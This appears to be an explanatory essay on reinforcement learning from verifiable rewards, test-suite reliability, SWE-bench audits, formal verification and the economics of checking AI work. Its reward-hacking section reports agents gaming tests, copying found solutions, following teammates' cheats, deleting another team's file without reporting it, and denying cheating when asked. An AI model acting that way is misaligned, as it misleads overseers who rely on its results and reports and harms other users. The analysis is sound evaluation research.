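The effect mostly disappeared in other model families. The OLMo models gained substantially only from correct scores, and Llama models often didn't improve or got worse when trained on false ones. Correct scores also worked clearly better on the 2025 AIME, whose problems appeared after the models' training data ended. The other scores changed accuracy on that test by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

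Other researchers have offered different explanations. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the results to data contamination, meaning that the model had already met the test problems during its earlier training. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise argues that false scores activate memorised shortcuts. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports using training data believed to be uncontaminated, and finds that random scores mainly change how varied the model's output is. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object to the baseline. They argue that a model that supposedly learned to reason better should at least outscore its untrained version when that version is given a few worked examples in the prompt, which requires no extra training.

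These explanations are compatible, and they are all reasons not to treat a higher score as proof that the checker taught the model something. Much of the early research on RLVR used Qwen models, so some of its reported gains may have had little to do with the checker. But random scores can't explain the OLMo results, or the advantage of correct scores on new problems.

### When training reaches problems the base model can't solve

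The main reply to Yue and colleagues came from ProRL, which trained a model for much longer and on more varied tasks, and periodically reset the reference copy that limits the model's drift. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, says that ProRL kept expanding what the model could solve on some hard coding tasks and some unfamiliar ones, but that its gains levelled off on others. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) notes that the expansion came on tasks the base model was poor at, such as puzzles in which letters form two-dimensional patterns.

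That paper reports a cleaner case of its own, using a family of synthetic programming puzzles that required an unfamiliar strategy. The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, fully solved none of them in 128 attempts. After reinforcement learning in stages on 742 puzzles, it solved the whole family.

Abdulsalam and colleagues studied this process by training a small model from scratch on a toy language. The model had to reduce a string of letters to one target letter by applying known rules. Some strings were too long to solve rule by rule within its 256-token limit, so the model had to find valid shortcuts that combined several rules. The untrained model solved 17.5% of the test problems within 1,024 attempts, and none at the two hardest levels. After training with only a right-or-wrong score on the final letter, it reliably solved the hard problems within 16 attempts.

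Since the researchers knew every rule, they could classify every step. The model first got better at applying single rules. Shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 training iterations and had overtaken single rules by about 12,500. The model also reused these shortcuts on new problems. A short run would not have shown the shortcuts spreading at all. The same thing happened when the researchers trained Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, to simplify logic circuits.

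In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) give the best explanation so far for why Yue and colleagues found the opposite. Zhang and colleagues trained small models on arithmetic word problems that took 2 to 10 operations, then applied reinforcement learning at different levels of difficulty. On problems of the original length, the models became more reliable but solved nothing new within 128 attempts. When the reinforcement learning problems took 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could only occasionally solve, the models did solve new problems, including some with up to 20 operations. Training on problems far beyond the base model's ability did not help. On this account, Yue and colleagues found no expansion in what the models could solve because they tested standard mathematics and code, which were already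 common in the base models' training data.

This is consistent with how advantages are calculated. If every attempt at a problem fails, every advantage is zero. As *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out, the problems that most require new methods therefore give no training signal. It proposes a curriculum in which the model practises on problems that get harder as it improves.

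*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) distinguishes two reasons for total failure. A model may lack a skill that a problem requires, or it may have every skill but be unable to combine them. In experiments on three small models, some versions could carry out every individual step but failed to improve because they never produced a complete solution during training. A modest number of examples showing how to combine the steps was enough for reinforcement learning to start working.

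The trillion-parameter run is consistent with this. Tang and colleagues report that the model first became able to solve more kinds of problem, then over a long phase mainly became more reliable at solving them.

RLVR can produce new abilities, at least in controlled settings, but only if the model succeeds occasionally at the start. This complicates the premise that a good checker speeds up training, because mathematics and code have an enormous supply of written examples as well as good checkers. A domain with an equally good checker but very little written material might advance much more slowly.

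### Transfer to tasks without a checker

Easily checked domains would have no lasting lead if skill learned from a checker carried over fully to other work. It does carry over well between similar skills. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) trained a model to write programs in Dafny, a language whose checker proves that the code meets its specification. The model's success rate on Verus, a similar system for another language, rose from 17.2% to 36.6%, even though the model had never trained on Verus. It also made more syntax errors there than before the training. The model had apparently learned something general about writing provable code but was still bad at the new language's grammar.

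Tasks without any checker are the harder test. *Where and What to Reward?* offers the most direct comparison, since it kept the algorithm and the number of prompts fixed. These are its results for a 4-billion-parameter base model trained on 5,000 prompts:

| Training | Maths (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | Chat (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
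| Maths, checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Maths, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Half maths with checker, half chat with reward model | 81.0 | 81.7 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics with a checker raised the coding score by 24.4 points, even though the prompts contained almost no programming. Although the checker never scored a conversation, the training also produced 45% of the improvement that chat training gave on one chat benchmark and 71% on the other.

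The starting point probably inflates this gain, however, because a base model has not yet learned to behave like an assistant, and almost any training that rewards complete, orderly answers will help. Tülu 3 started its RLVR stage from models that could already hold a conversation, and its chat scores rose by only 0.2 to 1.6 points. The two experiments differ too much for a precise comparison, but together they suggest that training against a checker gives a base model a large one-time improvement in open-ended work and a finished assistant a much smaller one.

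More checkable material doesn't seem to close the gap. Other researchers trained General-Reasoner on 46 times as many questions with known answers, from many subjects, but it did about as well on the two chat benchmarks as the model trained on 5,000 maths problems. A checker that compares final answers gives no credit for clarity, tone or a sensible choice of what to include, however many questions it marks. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) argues that in open-ended writing, models trained without a reliable checker tend to produce fluent text of low quality.

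Earlier exposure also limits transfer. Zhang and colleagues tested whether their models could apply the same arithmetic in a new setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. Reinforcement learning failed to transfer the skill when the new setting made up none of the original training data, or only 0.1% of it. It succeeded at 1%, even on the longest problems.

The survey reports similarly mixed results. In one controlled study, reinforcement learning on mathematics preserved or improved several other abilities more reliably than imitating worked solutions did. In another, the reasoning that models learned through RLVR helped much less with general questions than with checkable ones.

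## What a passed test does and does not show

In software, the same test suite can score a model's attempts during training and help a customer decide whether to accept the finished code. Each test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the one the test's author expected. How well the suite works for either purpose depends on how reliably it separates good code from bad.

A test suite can only sample the possible inputs. METR's *Research Update* (2025), a small experiment by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, included a task to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji. The person who originally did this task wrote 26 test cases, which cover empty text, negative positions, Hindi, Chinese and emoji with different skin tones. But people could give the function any text, so a version that passes all 26 may still fail on a writing system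 the tests don't include.

No matter how many inputs you test, running a function doesn't show whether the next programmer will understand it or whether it duplicates code the project already has. Software can also pass every test and still defeat the purpose of the request. Suppose a shop asks for a discount code that works once per customer, and nobody tests what happens when a customer opens a second account. Customers may then be able to use the discount as often as they like.

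### How much a pass is worth

Suppose 60% of a model's outputs are right, every right output passes the test, and 30% of the wrong ones pass too. Out of 100 outputs, all 60 right ones and 12 of the 40 wrong ones pass. A pass therefore raises the chance that an output is right from 60% to 83% (60 of 72).

The general formula is Bayes' theorem:

P(right | pass) = *q*·*s* / (*q*·*s* + (1 − *q*)·*f*)

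Here *q* is the share of all outputs that are right, *s* is the share of right outputs that pass, and *f* is the share of wrong outputs that pass (the false acceptance rate).

Now suppose training makes the model better at getting wrong outputs past the test, so that *f* rises to 80% while *q* stays at 60%. Then 32 of the 40 wrong outputs pass, making 92 passes in total, and only 65% of those are right. The pass rate has risen from 72% to 92%, but the model gets no more of its outputs right than before. For 83% of passes to be right again, the model would have to get 80% of its outputs right.

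A pass multiplies the odds that an output is right by *s*/*f*, which is about 3.3 in the first case and 1.25 in the second. If every wrong output passed, the factor would be 1 and users would learn nothing from a pass. If only 5% of wrong outputs passed, an output that passed would have a 97% chance of being right.

All of this depends on what counts as "right". A suite that catches nearly every function that returns a wrong answer but passes every unreadable one has a low *f* for correctness and an *f* of 100% for readability.

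### Patches that pass and maintainers' decisions

METR's 2025 experiment measured this difference on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own programmers 1.3 hours on average. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, attempted each one without seeing the tests, and 38% of its attempts passed. METR's staff then read 15 of the submissions and judged that none could be merged (added to the project's main code) without substantial extra work.

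Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. The staff found these problems:

| Problem | Submissions that failed the tests (11) | Submissions that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code quality | 64% | 50% |

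Passing the tests was some evidence that a submission's core function worked, although one of the four passing submissions got it wrong. Passing and failing submissions looked much alike on the other problems, so a pass was almost no evidence of good documentation or tidy code. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a passing submission, about a third of the time the whole task had taken. Four submissions is a very small sample, and these are mature projects with unusually strict standards. A programmer writing a script for personal use might have been happy with the three submissions that worked.

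A larger study used SWE-bench Verified, for a time the most widely quoted test of AI coding. Each task comes from a real problem reported to one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code as it stood at the time, and has to write a patch (a set of changes). Hidden tests then grade the patch. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, and the others check that the patch hasn't broken anything else.

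In METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three of these projects reviewed 296 patches that five AI models wrote for 95 tasks. Nearly all of the patches had passed the hidden tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written a patch, and METR asked them to decide whether to merge it as they would in their normal work.

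The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, and approved only 68% of them, so their decisions are themselves a noisy measure of quality. On average they rated the human patches as about 90% of the way to being mergeable, which suggests that many of their objections were small. To adjust for the noise, METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches approved would score 50%.

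Even after this correction, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than on the tests. Many rejections were for style or for ignoring the project's conventions, but other patches broke unrelated code or didn't fix the reported problem. Patches with either of these last two faults were false acceptances even by the tests' own standard.

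Code quality has improved as test scores rose, which would not be expected if models learned only what tests reward. The main difference between Claude 4 Opus and its successor, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, was that maintainers had fewer complaints about code quality. Overall, maintainer approval rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but METR considers this weak evidence. The difference mostly disappears among models that were the best available when they came out, and in one of the three projects approval rose faster than test scores.

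The models also had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after the first review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so today's models may do considerably better.

### Tests that reject correct work

Tests can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in the tests or the task description for 59.4% of the audited tasks.

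In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, and its tests tried to load a function called "get_annotation". A model that solved the problem but chose another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra functionality that the description left out. One description covered a single bug, but its tests came from a patch that fixed three.

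These faulty tasks make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, so a model with no prior knowledge of the tests could hardly score above 84%. The best models had reached 80.9%, so further progress would mostly have required guessing or remembering what the tests checked for.

OpenAI found that models remembered some of the tasks. The projects are public, and developers train models on public code. When OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all three could reproduce some of the original human fixes or exact details of the task descriptions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning referred to a setting that was missing from the task description but introduced in a later version of the software. A recalled patch may be correct, but it is poor evidence that the model could fix a new bug.

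OpenAI therefore stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken, again often because the tests are too strict. A separate audit of the full set, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimates that 15 to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable.

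METR's maintainers, by contrast, reviewed failed patches for 27 SWE-bench Verified tasks and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid patch. The result probably differs from OpenAI's because OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model kept failing, and faulty tests would be common among those. That selection also made OpenAI's audit of Verified poorly suited to finding tests that are too easy to pass. The audit of SWE-Bench Pro did look for such tests. Human reviewers judged that the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks was that the tests let incomplete work through, while the figure was 4.1% in a review led by AI agents.

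Strict tests that reject right outputs also make a pass less informative. If only 70% of right outputs pass in the first Bayes example, a passing output has a 78% chance of being right instead of 83%, because wrong outputs make up a larger share of the passes. Such tests distort training too, because a correct patch with the wrong function name gets the same score as a useless one, so the model learns to guess at hidden requirements.

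### Reward hacking

A wrong output can pass by accident, when the model makes a mistake that the tests don't cover. It can also pass through reward hacking, when the model exploits a gap in the check, for example by interfering with the scoring or looking up an answer that it should have worked out. In several of METR's 2025 runs, the agent found the human programmer's solution online, and METR had to exclude those runs. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro after some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

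Reinforcement learning gives a cheat that passes the test the same reward as a genuine solution, and on a hard task the model may find the cheat much sooner.

How often agents cheat on tests also depends heavily on the circumstances in which they work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents in total. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Of those that later saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% also cheated again on a different task with no teammates' work to copy, compared with 32% of agents that had seen none.

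Measuring how often models cheat is hard, because someone has to recognise a cheat that was good enough to pass a test. Researchers usually rely on human readers or another model, and both can miss it, as Efroni points out in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026). Efroni builds known loopholes into the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This gives reliable counts for the planted loopholes, but an agent may find others.

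The broadest current comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security start-up Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It reports how often agents running on 20 different models cheated on ordinary tasks, as a share of runs averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8%, and that the seven lowest rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models.

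The scenarios cover three kinds of behaviour that Faisal counts as cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one scenario, the agent has to free up space in storage that several teams share. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. A check on free space would have passed.

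These rates differ from *f* in the Bayes formula because Gray Swan counts cheating as a share of all runs, while *f* is the share of wrong outputs that pass, including those caused by honest mistakes. A model that never cheats can still have a high *f* if the tests check too little. In METR's 2025 experiment, none of the four submissions that passed involved cheating, but none was ready to merge.

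The large differences between models suggest that developers can reduce reward hacking considerably, but scenarios written by a testing company may not match the opportunities to cheat that agents meet in practice. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK government's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most didn't admit it when asked. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, published by Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving in everyday use, of which an automated classifier labelled 217 as reward hacking. Nobody has verified these reports, and they can't show how common reward hacking is, because nobody knows how many runs they come from.

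### Proof in place of tests

Formal verification removes the problem of untested inputs. Someone states a property precisely, such as "this program never reads memory outside its own area". A person or a model then writes a proof that the property holds for every possible input, and a proof checker confirms that the proof is valid. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann argues in *Prediction* (2025) that this suits AI especially well, because the checker will reject any invalid proof a language model writes.

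Until recently, formally verifying a single program took experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs use).

The project started from fuzz tests, which run a library on huge numbers of generated inputs to find crashes. Even years of fuzzing can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, since a file of just 100 bytes can have more than 10²⁴⁰ different contents. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, explains that the developers automatically converted these tests into formal statements, which Claude then had to prove. The proofs came to about 180 million lines, too many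 for a person to review, but a proof checker makes that review unnecessary. Along the way, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved 239 test programs will exit normally on inputs under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers write into the code). The proofs apply to programs running on a mathematical model of a RISC-V chip (a type of processor) and the Linux operating system. They don't cover the library they test when it is compiled for a different processor, or parts of it that the test programs never call.

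A proof that software never crashes doesn't cover most of what a user wants from the software. For example, a decompression library that ignored its input and always returned an empty file would never crash, and a proof of that would be valid. The proof would fail only if the original test included an assertion about the file's contents.

Real software has less absurd versions of this problem. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with logic bugs, in which software breaks unwritten rules for how it should behave. These bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. For example, a banking program can pay the right amount into the wrong account without crashing.

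Proving a stronger property can rule out more errors. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, follows the format's published specification. A decompressor that always returned an empty file would fail that standard. The proof was possible because people had already written down exactly what the format requires. Most software has no such document, and as Wentworth argued, writing one in a formal language can take as much work as writing the program. In the Bayes formula, a proof brings *f* almost to zero for the property as stated, but a program that has that property can still pass every time while doing the wrong thing altogether.

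### The same test in training and in use

Training a model on a weak test reinforces the wrong outputs that pass along with the correct ones. In the first Bayes example, 12 of the 72 passing outputs are wrong, so training reinforces one mistake for every five correct answers. When 80% of wrong outputs pass, it reinforces more than one mistake for every two correct answers. The problem can grow with each round of training, because the model becomes more likely to repeat the kinds of mistakes that pass.

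A customer who learned from an older model that passing code is usually fine cannot tell from the test results that *f* has gone up. The passes look the same and there are more of them, so the customer is likely to delegate more and read less of the code just as reading it becomes more important.

Using separate tests for training and acceptance helps, because a model can't adapt to the specific gaps in a test that wasn't used to train it. It helps much less if both tests omit the same things. For example, if neither set of unit tests checks documentation, an undocumented patch can pass both, however carefully the developer keeps them separate.

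This makes software a less clear-cut case of cheap verification than the argument assumes. Tests can show with little effort whether a function returns the right answer on many inputs, and proofs can now extend some guarantees to all inputs. But in METR's studies, someone still had to read the code to judge whether a change belonged in the project and did what the requester had in mind.

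## When the cost of checking makes delegation worthwhile

Reading an agent's patch takes a programmer's time, and sometimes that time is worth more than what the agent saved. Delegation is worthwhile only if the whole process, including the check and the clean-up after failures, costs less than doing the work by hand.

### One attempt, then a person

Suppose someone gives a task to an agent, checks the result once, and does the task by hand if the result fails the check. Seven quantities decide whether this was worthwhile:

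- *h*: the cost of doing the task oneself
- *s*: the cost of specifying it, mainly writing instructions (not the pass rate that *s* stood for in the Bayes formula)
- *c*: the cost of the AI run
- *k*: the cost of a check
- *p*: the chance that the output is right
- *β*: the chance that the check accepts a wrong output, which the Bayes formula called *f*
- *L*: the loss from accepting a wrong output

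The person always pays for the instructions, the run and the check. If the output is wrong and the check catches it, the person also pays *h* to do the task by hand. If the error gets past the check, the person loses *L* instead. Delegation is worthwhile if the expected total is less than *h*:

*s* + *c* + *k* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *β*)*h* + (1 − *p*)*βL* < *h*

In a hypothetical example, a task costs $200 to do by hand. Delegating it to an agent costs $10 for writing the instructions and $2 for the run. The agent gets the task right half the time, the check misses 5% of wrong outputs, and each missed error costs $500. On average, redoing rejected work by hand adds $95 and missed errors add $12.50. If a check costs $1, delegation costs $120.50 in total and saves $79.50. If a check costs $100, the total is $219.50, which is $19.50 more than doing the task by hand.

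The break-even price for a check is $80.50, about 40% of the cost of doing the task. When both costs are only for the same person's time, that percentage is the checking ratio, which is the human time needed to check an output divided by the human time needed to produce it unaided.

A cheap check makes an unreliable agent useful because failed attempts waste less money. A failed attempt wastes $13 with the $1 check and $112 with the $100 check. Delegation therefore saves money once the agent is right 13% of the time with the $1 check, compared with 59% for the $100 check. Even if models improved equally fast at everything, people would start delegating work that is cheap to check much earlier, as the premise about delegation predicts.

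The check also has to catch errors reliably. If 80% of the agent's wrong outputs pass the $1 check, the expected cost rises to $233, because undetected errors now cost $200 on average.

One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower* applies similar reasoning to GDPval, an OpenAI test in which experts compared AI work with that of professionals. The tasks took professionals seven hours on average, checking took about an hour, and the experts rated work by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 models as good as or better than the human work 72% of the time. The newsletter estimates that someone who tried the AI first, and did the task themselves when its work fell short, would save three hours per task. Checking every answer and redoing 28% of them would take about three hours per task, saving four, so the estimate leaves roughly an hour for writing the request. It also assumes that the person recognises every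 bad answer.

### Retries

When a check costs $1, it makes little sense to give up on the agent after one failure. The person can run it again until an output passes. If *a* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*β* is the chance that the check accepts any one attempt, the agent needs 1/*a* attempts on average. The person writes the instructions once, so the expected cost is

*s* + [*c* + *k* + (1 − *p*)*βL*] / *a*

In the example, *a* is 0.525, which means about 1.9 attempts.

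| Cost of a check | One attempt, then by hand | Retries until acceptance | Lowest *p* at which one attempt pays | Lowest *p* at which retries pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $120.50 | about $39.50 | 13% | 9% |
| $100 | $219.50 | about $228 | 59% | 57% |

With the same agent in both rows, retries reduce the cost by two-thirds when checks are cheap and increase it slightly when they are expensive. Work that is cheap to check therefore has an advantage that a model's success rate on a single attempt doesn't measure.

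Each retry also adds another chance that the check will accept a wrong output. The share of tasks that end with an undetected error rises from 2.5% with one attempt to 4.8% with retries. False acceptances matter most when the agent is weak. If the $1 check never accepted a wrong output, even an agent that was right 2% of the time would be worth using, at an expected cost of $160. With a 5% false acceptance rate, the same agent would lose money, because most of the outputs that passed would be wrong.

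The calculation assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. Suppose instead that the agent always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest. Its success rate is still 50%, but on the tasks it can't solve, it will keep trying until the check accepts a wrong output. The expected cost with the $1 check is then $291.50. Limiting the number of attempts prevents most of this cost. Later attempts can also improve when the check shows what went wrong, as an error message from a failed test often does.

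Glyph's *The Futzing Fraction* (2025) divides the time and money spent on one attempt (writing a prompt, waiting, checking and paying for the AI) by the product of the chance of success and the time a person would need unaided. A result above 1 means that the AI wastes time. Glyph's example, which deliberately favours the AI, is a task that would take a person 45 minutes. Each attempt takes five minutes to prompt, one to run and five to check. The fraction is 0.49 if the agent needs two attempts on average, 0.98 if it needs four and 1.22 if it needs five. It climbs quickly because the user writes a new prompt for each attempt.

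The formula leaves out errors that get past the check, which Glyph considers a real problem but hard to model. Glyph also expects people to overestimate the success rate and underestimate the checking time, because they remember the ten-minute prompt that replaced four hours of work and forget the failed prompts before it. Checking an AI's work can also take longer than checking a colleague's, because a colleague who doesn't understand the subject often misuses its vocabulary, while a language model sounds like an expert even when it is wrong.

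### Reliable agents, low stakes and lighter checks

Delegation can still be worthwhile when checking is expensive, if the agent is good enough. With the $100 check and one attempt, raising the agent's chance of success, *p*, from 50% to 90% lowers the expected cost from $219.50 to $133.50.

Lower stakes help by reducing the need to check. If *L*, the cost of an undetected error, is $100 instead of $500, accepting every output without checking costs only $62 on average. Delegating with the $100 check would still cost $207 even if *L* were zero, because most of the expense is the check and the rework.

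More generally, a check is worth its price only if

*k* < (1 − *p*)(1 − *β*)(*L* − *h*)

Catching an error avoids the loss *L*, but the person must then spend *h* redoing the work. If *L* is $500, a check is worth up to $142.50 when the agent is right half the time, but only $28.50 when it is right 90% of the time. The cost of checking therefore matters less to the decision as agents improve.

Checking less thoroughly can also make delegation worthwhile. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, the worker chooses how much effort to spend on checking, and each extra bit of effort catches fewer errors than the last. Suppose that in the example, a $20 skim catches 80% of errors, while the $100 review catches 95%. Delegating with the skim costs $162, which is less than doing the task by hand, whereas delegating with the full review did not save money.

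That paper also drops the assumption that a person's own work is always right, and gives the worker and the employer different stakes. In its main numerical example, the employer loses twice as much as the worker when a task fails. A worker can then save effort by delegating to the AI and checking its work lightly, but leave the employer worse off, even without being careless or misjudging the AI.

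### Catalini, Hui and Wu's model

Three business-school researchers, Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu, apply a similar comparison to the whole economy in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. AGI is artificial general intelligence, here meaning AI that can work with broad autonomy across many tasks. Each task in their model has two costs:

cost to automate = complexity / (computing power × knowledge)

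cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback delay / expert's experience

Complexity is roughly how much someone would have to measure to do the task. Knowledge includes public information and firms' private data. The feedback delay is the time until it becomes clear whether an output was good, which is milliseconds for a compiler error and years for a venture capital investment. Catalini, Hui and Wu include the whole delay because whoever approves the work remains responsible for it until then. Experience shortens the effective delay because an expert can often foresee how something will turn out.

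Firms automate a task when doing so costs less than a human wage. They can afford to verify it when verification costs less than the maximum they would pay for safety on that task. These two thresholds divide all work into four regimes. The shares below are invented to show how the model works.

| Regime | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to verify? | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Industrial Zone | Yes | Yes | 40% |
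| Runaway Risk Zone | Yes | No | 30% |
| Human Artisan Zone | No | Yes | 10% |
| Pure Tacit Zone | No | No | 20% |

The "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify. Here it is 70% − 50%, or 20 percentage points. This understates the danger, because 30% of tasks are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. The gap is smaller than that because it also subtracts the 10% of tasks that people can afford to verify but agents can't yet do cheaply. Catalini, Hui and Wu acknowledge the problem and note that the gap can be negative even while some risky work remains.

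Wu (2026) divides tasks into measurable and non-measurable ones in *Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not*, a set of slides for a public meeting on AI and jobs. This division replaces the one economists have often drawn between routine work, which machines can take over, and non-routine work, which they can't. On Wu's view, years of training don't protect a job if someone can measure its results.

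### Why human checking might stay scarce

Computing power can grow very quickly, but experts have a fixed number of hours and take years to train. Catalini, Hui and Wu argue that automation will also reduce the supply of experts, because people learn to judge work by doing it. They call this the "missing junior loop". In the simplest version of their model, experience settles at the level

experience = (time on routine work + time on simulated practice) / rate at which skills fade

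If people spend 40% of their time on routine work and 10% on practice, and agents then cut routine work to 10% of their time, experience eventually falls by 60%. At a fixed wage, verification becomes two and a half times as expensive. As early evidence, the paper cites a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. This decline is consistent with the paper's argument, but it doesn't show that checking has become worse or more expensive.

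Experts who remain also help to replace themselves, since each correction they make can become training data. Catalini, Hui and Wu call this the "codifier's curse".

Their last reason is that top experts may become too expensive. If an expert's wage rises faster than the time their experience saves, verification by more experienced people costs more. This conflicts with the missing junior loop, in which losing experience makes verification more expensive. With steeply rising wages, the same formula implies that losing experience makes it cheaper. Both effects could be real, but a consistent model would have to separate how experienced one person is from how many people have that experience.

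### How unverified output spreads

Catalini, Hui and Wu expect competition to push firms into the Runaway Risk Zone, and they estimate the result like this:

harmful output = (1 − alignment) × (1 − verified share) × agent labour

Alignment measures, from 0 to 1, how closely agents' behaviour matches what people want. In the invented economy above, 30 of every 70 tasks that agents do (43%) are unverified. If alignment is 0.9, about 4.3% of agent labour is harmful. Ten times as much agent labour would do ten times as much harm, even if alignment stayed the same. In the model, alignment declines as the measurability gap widens unless people spend more time on oversight.

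The paper calls this output a "Trojan Horse" because it looks like good work when it arrives. For example, an automated hedge fund may earn steady returns for years by taking on a small risk of ruin, and its results look excellent until the ruin occurs.

Firms accept such risks partly because other people bear some of the loss. In the delegation example, suppose an undetected error does $500 of damage but the firm pays only $100 of it. Accepting everything unchecked then costs the firm $62 per task but costs society as a whole $262, more than the $200 cost of doing the work by hand. Better checking also produces tools and lessons that competitors can use, so each firm has a reason to let others pay for it. If customers can't tell checked work from unchecked work, the unchecked work may drive checked work out of the market because it is cheaper.

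Murray reports in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify* that Catalini cites the 2010 flash crash, when automated trading contributed to a sudden collapse in share prices, as an example of hidden risk. The crash shows that automated systems can fail in ways their operators don't understand. It is weaker evidence that bad work slowly builds up across an economy, which nobody has measured.

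Liability is the remedy that follows most directly from the model. If the firm had to pay the full $500, using the agent without checks would no longer make sense. Catalini, Hui and Wu expect some firms to start selling insured results, with the seller covering the cost of mistakes. But they concede that private capital may be unable to insure the largest risks from near-AGI systems. Insurers also can't set a price without reliable records of failures.

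### Which assumptions carry the result

The prediction of a widening gap follows almost directly from the definitions. Computing power lowers the cost to automate but doesn't appear in the basic cost to verify, so unlimited growth in computing power must eventually make every task cheap to automate while human experience still limits verification. Catalini, Hui and Wu also count any check that becomes automatic, such as a unit test, as execution instead of verification, so verification is by definition the checking that only people can do. The model doesn't predict how much of that checking there will be, which is the important question.

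The model also has no equivalent of *p*, the chance that an agent gets a particular task right. Its only measure of reliability is a single alignment score for the whole economy. A task that agents get right 999 times in 1,000 would still fall in the Runaway Risk Zone if nobody could afford to check it. In the delegation example, using such an agent unchecked would cost $12.50, and refusing to use it would be a mistake.

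The cost to verify also leaves out the time it takes to read something, so its formula gives zero for a thousand-page output with instant feedback. The delegation formula avoids this problem because it separates the effort of checking (*k*) from the loss if the check fails (*L*).

Catalini, Hui and Wu do discuss lighter checks, and they expect firms to review samples of agents' work as its volume grows. But their basic model classes each task as either affordable to verify or not, so it can't represent the $20 skim. The wage, the verification budget and the growth of computing power are also set outside the model. They say the budget would depend on liability in a fuller model, but they only sketch their extensions and leave the full versions to a later draft. Catalini's research page at MIT still lists the paper as a working paper.

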